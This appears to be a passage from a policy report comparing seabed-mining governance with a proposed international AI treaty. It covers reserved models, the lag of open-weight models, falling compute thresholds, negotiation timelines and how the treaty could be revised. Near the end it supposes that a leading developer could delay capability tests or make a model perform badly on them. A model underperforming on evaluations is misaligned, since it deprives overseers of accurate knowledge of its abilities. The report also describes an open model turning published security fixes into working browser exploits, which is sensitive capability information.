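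A contractor can give back part of a deposit because it can't keep a copy. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that in July 2026 the Authority's Council noted two such cases. South Korea had given up a third of its exploration area for cobalt-rich crusts, and a German government institute had given up three-quarters of its area for sulphides. Neither can keep others out of the areas it gave up.

A developer could hand over a model and still keep a copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and there is no reliable way to prove to another government that all of them have been deleted. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but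 one can accept this point without sharing that aim. Compliance with a clause requiring a contractor to return or destroy a model would be very hard to verify, so the institution has to decide before training starts who may hold copies.

A model is easier to share than a mine because using it does not deplete it. A tonne of nickel goes to one buyer, whereas thirty governments can use the same model at once. They would still have to share the chips that run it. If members want to send five million requests an hour to a data centre that can process three million, the treaty needs a rule about whose requests go first. It would therefore set quotas of computing time instead of boundaries between mining sites.

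The seabed method of dividing a site also requires both sides to know roughly what they are dividing. Suppose a developer planned two training runs of equal cost and let the institution choose one. Neither side would know which would produce the better model, so the institution would in effect be choosing at random. Belfield explains that governments use training compute as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

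Seabed mining could do severe and perhaps permanent damage, but a regulator can assess each site beforehand and order a contractor to stop. A model's harm isn't confined to one site. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Firefox's developers had published fixes for security flaws in the browser but had not yet sent them to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so approval has to come before release. People in countries outside the institution would share the risk, which is a good reason to give those countries the test results even if they haven't invested.

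### How long a reserved model would last

A seabed mining applicant gives up a second mine site, called the reserved area. An AI treaty could copy this rule by requiring a developer to give the institution a copy of its best model. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest how quickly that copy would become outdated. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one capability score and records which model scores highest.

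GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that have led since then held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Some of these leads ended by margins small enough to be measurement error, so counting only clear changes would make several of them moderately longer. A model that has just lost the lead is still almost as good as its successor.

For the institution, it matters more how soon everyone else can get something equally good for free. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up when its score is statistically hard to distinguish from the older closed model's. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and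 the leading companies don't always release their best systems. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October.

If the institution received its copy on 1 January and spent a year hiring staff and agreeing on how to use it, anyone could download a model five to eight months more advanced by the end of that year. By contrast, the Enterprise will have at least 15 years after it becomes independent to submit a plan for a reserved site, and the site will lose no ore in the meantime.

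A right to every new model would keep its value much better than a copy of one model. Shares in a joint venture, which the seabed rules have offered as an alternative since 2010, would too, because a shareholder also gains from models the company hasn't built yet. The equity option is therefore the better of the two seabed methods to borrow.

An old copy of a model would still be useful. A model that can translate court documents in January can still do so in December, and the institution's testers could learn from studying it. It could also remain dangerous after customers had switched to better products. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, its weights should stay secret until models with the same ability are public, even if it no longer earns money.

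### Where the contrast is weaker

Although the ore lasts, its value can change quickly. Nodules become less valuable if battery makers switch to designs without nickel or cobalt, and more valuable if someone invents a cheaper way to collect them. The 1982 production ceiling relied on the trend in nickel consumption, and negotiators abandoned the ceiling before anyone had mined any nodules.

Knowledge of the seabed is also incomplete. Contractors can measure the metal in a nodule much more easily than they can predict how mining will affect the life around it. A discovery about deep-sea life could make a site unusable even though its metal content hadn't changed. In July 2026, Vanuatu asked the Authority's Assembly to identify the most important gaps in the science. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that members distinguished between the best science available and enough science to justify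 a decision, but reached no consensus on what to do.

AI depends on physical things that are scarce and hard to hide. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, although a few are enough to run it. A relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

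Seabed-style registration and inspection could work reasonably well for the sites where developers train models, but much less well for finished models. A treaty could also divide data-centre capacity for several years at a time, since buildings and power supplies last much longer than a model's lead over its competitors. This would become harder if chips spread to many small owners. Barnett thinks it would be difficult to track the chips down again, and almost impossible to undo improvements in training methods.

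### A threshold that has to move

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought uses a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP as a proxy for ability, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need 10²⁷/*r*² in two years.

The table shows the result for several rates. The last column shows how long the training would take if it used all the computing capacity planned for EFAI, the European public laboratory.

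| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time on EFAI's planned capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10²⁷ | 7 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 21 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 25 days |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²³ | 1 day |

Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a laboratory could match a model at today's permission threshold with about a ninth of the computing, and could legally do so without permission.

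Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the usual threefold estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the frontier between 2023 and 2025. A newsletter from Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

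The rate of progress may also differ between large and small laboratories. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, a laboratory that never increased its computing power would gain less than the usual estimates suggest. However, the paper's experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so applying its conclusion to large models requires a lot of extrapolation.

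Better data may explain much of the progress too. Good data can come from a stronger model's answers, and training on them is called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of the training compute. MacAskill's project could therefore undermine its own threshold by selling access to its models. Its contracts should forbid customers from training competing models on the answers, although customers who did so gradually would be hard to catch.

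Belfield describes compute thresholds that rise over time, whereas Barnett argues that thresholds must fall, because the two have different purposes in mind. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest training runs has to rise, since the compute used for those runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the Safety Report. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to achieve that ability. MacAskill's threshold is mainly of this second kind, since he wants to stop outsiders from building AI that can automate AI research.

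A falling compute threshold would restrict more and more companies, including many with harmless products. If one consumer GPU were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer work. To postpone this, Barnett would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than inspecting large data centres.

### How long negotiations take

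Governments signed Intelsat's first agreements two years after Congress authorised COMSAT. Measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate helps show what two years of talks could mean for AI. A task's length is the time it takes a person to complete it.

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, to 64 times the original length. Governments that took two years to negotiate a treaty, starting when AI could do one-hour tasks, would sign it when AI could do 64-hour tasks, or more than a week and a half of full-time work.

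The doubling time is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a trend in test scores that corresponds to task lengths doubling roughly every four to five months. The statistical uncertainty in that trend alone means task lengths could grow anywhere from 28 to 140 times over two years. Converting test scores to task lengths adds more error, and the trend may not continue. Even if the doubling took seven months, task lengths would grow about 11 times over two years, turning an hour's task into more than a day's work.

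Intelsat's permanent terms took four years to negotiate and bring into force, according to Forethought.

The seabed mining rules have taken much longer than either. The Authority issued its first exploration rules, for nodules, in 2000, and added rules for sulphides in 2010 and for crusts in 2012. Work on the rules for commercial mining began in 2014, according to Gu, three years before researchers invented the transformer. The Council received the first text containing all the draft rules in March 2024, finished its first reading that summer and completed a second in July 2025. In July 2026 it was working on a third version, and disagreements remained over issues including environmental goals, monopolies and the rights of coastal states. The Authority still had no rules for commercial mining in late 2026, and the Assembly, which has to approve them, holds its next annual session in July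 2027.

The twelve years of negotiation have mostly kept the seabed mining industry waiting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many contractors spent much less on exploration than they had planned, and blamed the missing rules. The delay allows time for the research many governments want before mining starts, and it protects the seabed because a contractor that respects the Authority can't mine without its approval. An AI developer needs no such approval and can keep training and selling models while governments argue over a draft, so a delay of the same length would leave AI unregulated.

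### Ways to revise the agreement

A treaty can make some of its terms easier to change than others. Ownership and the division of profit could stay the same for decades, while computing limits, safety tests and security rules would need frequent revision. Investors care most about their ownership and share of the profit, although a technical rule that blocks a product also costs them money.

An interim agreement lets governments start before they have settled everything, as Intelsat's members did. Suppose a founder expects to earn $3 billion a year from its shares for 15 years, or $45 billion in total, ignoring interest. If there is a one-in-three chance that the permanent terms will halve the payments after year five, the expected total falls to $40 billion, and the founder will want to pay less for its shares. Intelsat limited this problem by requiring the permanent agreement to safeguard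 the members' investments, although COMSAT could still lose votes and its job as manager.

The greater difficulty for AI is bargaining power. In MacAskill's draft, the deadline for permanent terms depends on when AGI arrives, and an expert committee would decide when that has happened if necessary. By then, the leading country might have little reason to compromise and could stall. The treaty could discourage this by specifying less favourable terms for the leader if talks fail, such as the 40% limit on votes that Intelsat eventually adopted. The leader might still ignore the limit, but it couldn't claim to be following the treaty.

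Expiry dates create more uncertainty for investors. In the same example, if the whole arrangement ended after five years with an even chance of renewal, the founder's expected total would fall to $30 billion. Expiry also gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. The country with the strongest private developers would gain the most if the ban on frontier training outside the project lapsed. It would be safer if permissions, such as a licence to release a model, expired after a year or two, while prohibitions and duties of secrecy continued until the members replaced them.

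The members could instead agree to hold a review whenever AI reached a certain level of ability, which would probably work better than a fixed schedule. The Law of the Sea Convention, in force since 1994, calls for a review of the seabed regime every five years. By July 2025 the Assembly had reached only the second review, and it postponed discussing it. Some members wanted to finish the mining rules first.

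A review triggered by AI's ability has to start early enough to finish before the new rules are needed. If a review takes a year and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, members who want new rules in place before AI can do a month's work (about 160 hours) should begin the review when it can do 20-hour tasks. If the length doubles every three months, they should begin at ten hours. Investors would know what would trigger a review but not when it would happen.

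The leading developer would have an advantage here too, because it would know first that a model had reached the agreed level and could delay the tests or make the model do badly on them. Barnett warns that existing tests often miss important abilities and that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after a model has passed it. The members should therefore set the level low, have independent testers check whether models have reached it, and accept that some reviews will be unnecessary.

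The treaty could put technical rules in an annex that members can amend by majority vote, so that smaller changes would not need ratification by every parliament. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limits bind every party. MacAskill's draft would similarly let the project change its compute threshold, and would leave its safety policy to a supermajority vote.

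Whoever has the majority can use a technical change against competitors. If the United States used its majority to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, EFAI would need permission for a training run of less than four weeks. The treaty could let a simple majority lower the threshold by at most a factor of six in any year and require six of the nine founders to approve a larger cut. Investors in other laboratories could then plan at least a year ahead. But if efficiency improved more than sixfold in a year, the threshold would fall too slowly unless six founders agreed to a larger cut.

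Experts could make such changes faster than governments. For seabed mining, the 41 members of the Legal and Technical Commission are developing environmental limits and detailed standards to accompany the mining rules. The Commission favours specifying results and letting contractors choose their methods. In July 2026 the African states insisted that this approach must not replace minimum requirements, while China wanted to limit how many standards had to be ready before companies could apply. Delegating the technical work hasn't removed the political disagreements, and the Commission needs more staff to keep up.

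An AI committee would give the leading developers some influence over every revision, because they employ many of the experts. Investors would also have to accept that a few specialists could suddenly delay a valuable model. As a compromise, the committee could tighten a rule immediately, but the change would expire after 90 days unless the institution's members confirmed it. Only the members could loosen a rule.

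Even an emergency restriction can help the leading developer. If the committee lowers the training limit just after one developer has finished a model above the new limit, that developer keeps its model while its competitors have to stop training theirs. The committee should therefore also be able to restrict the use of existing models that exceed the new limit, including the institution's own.
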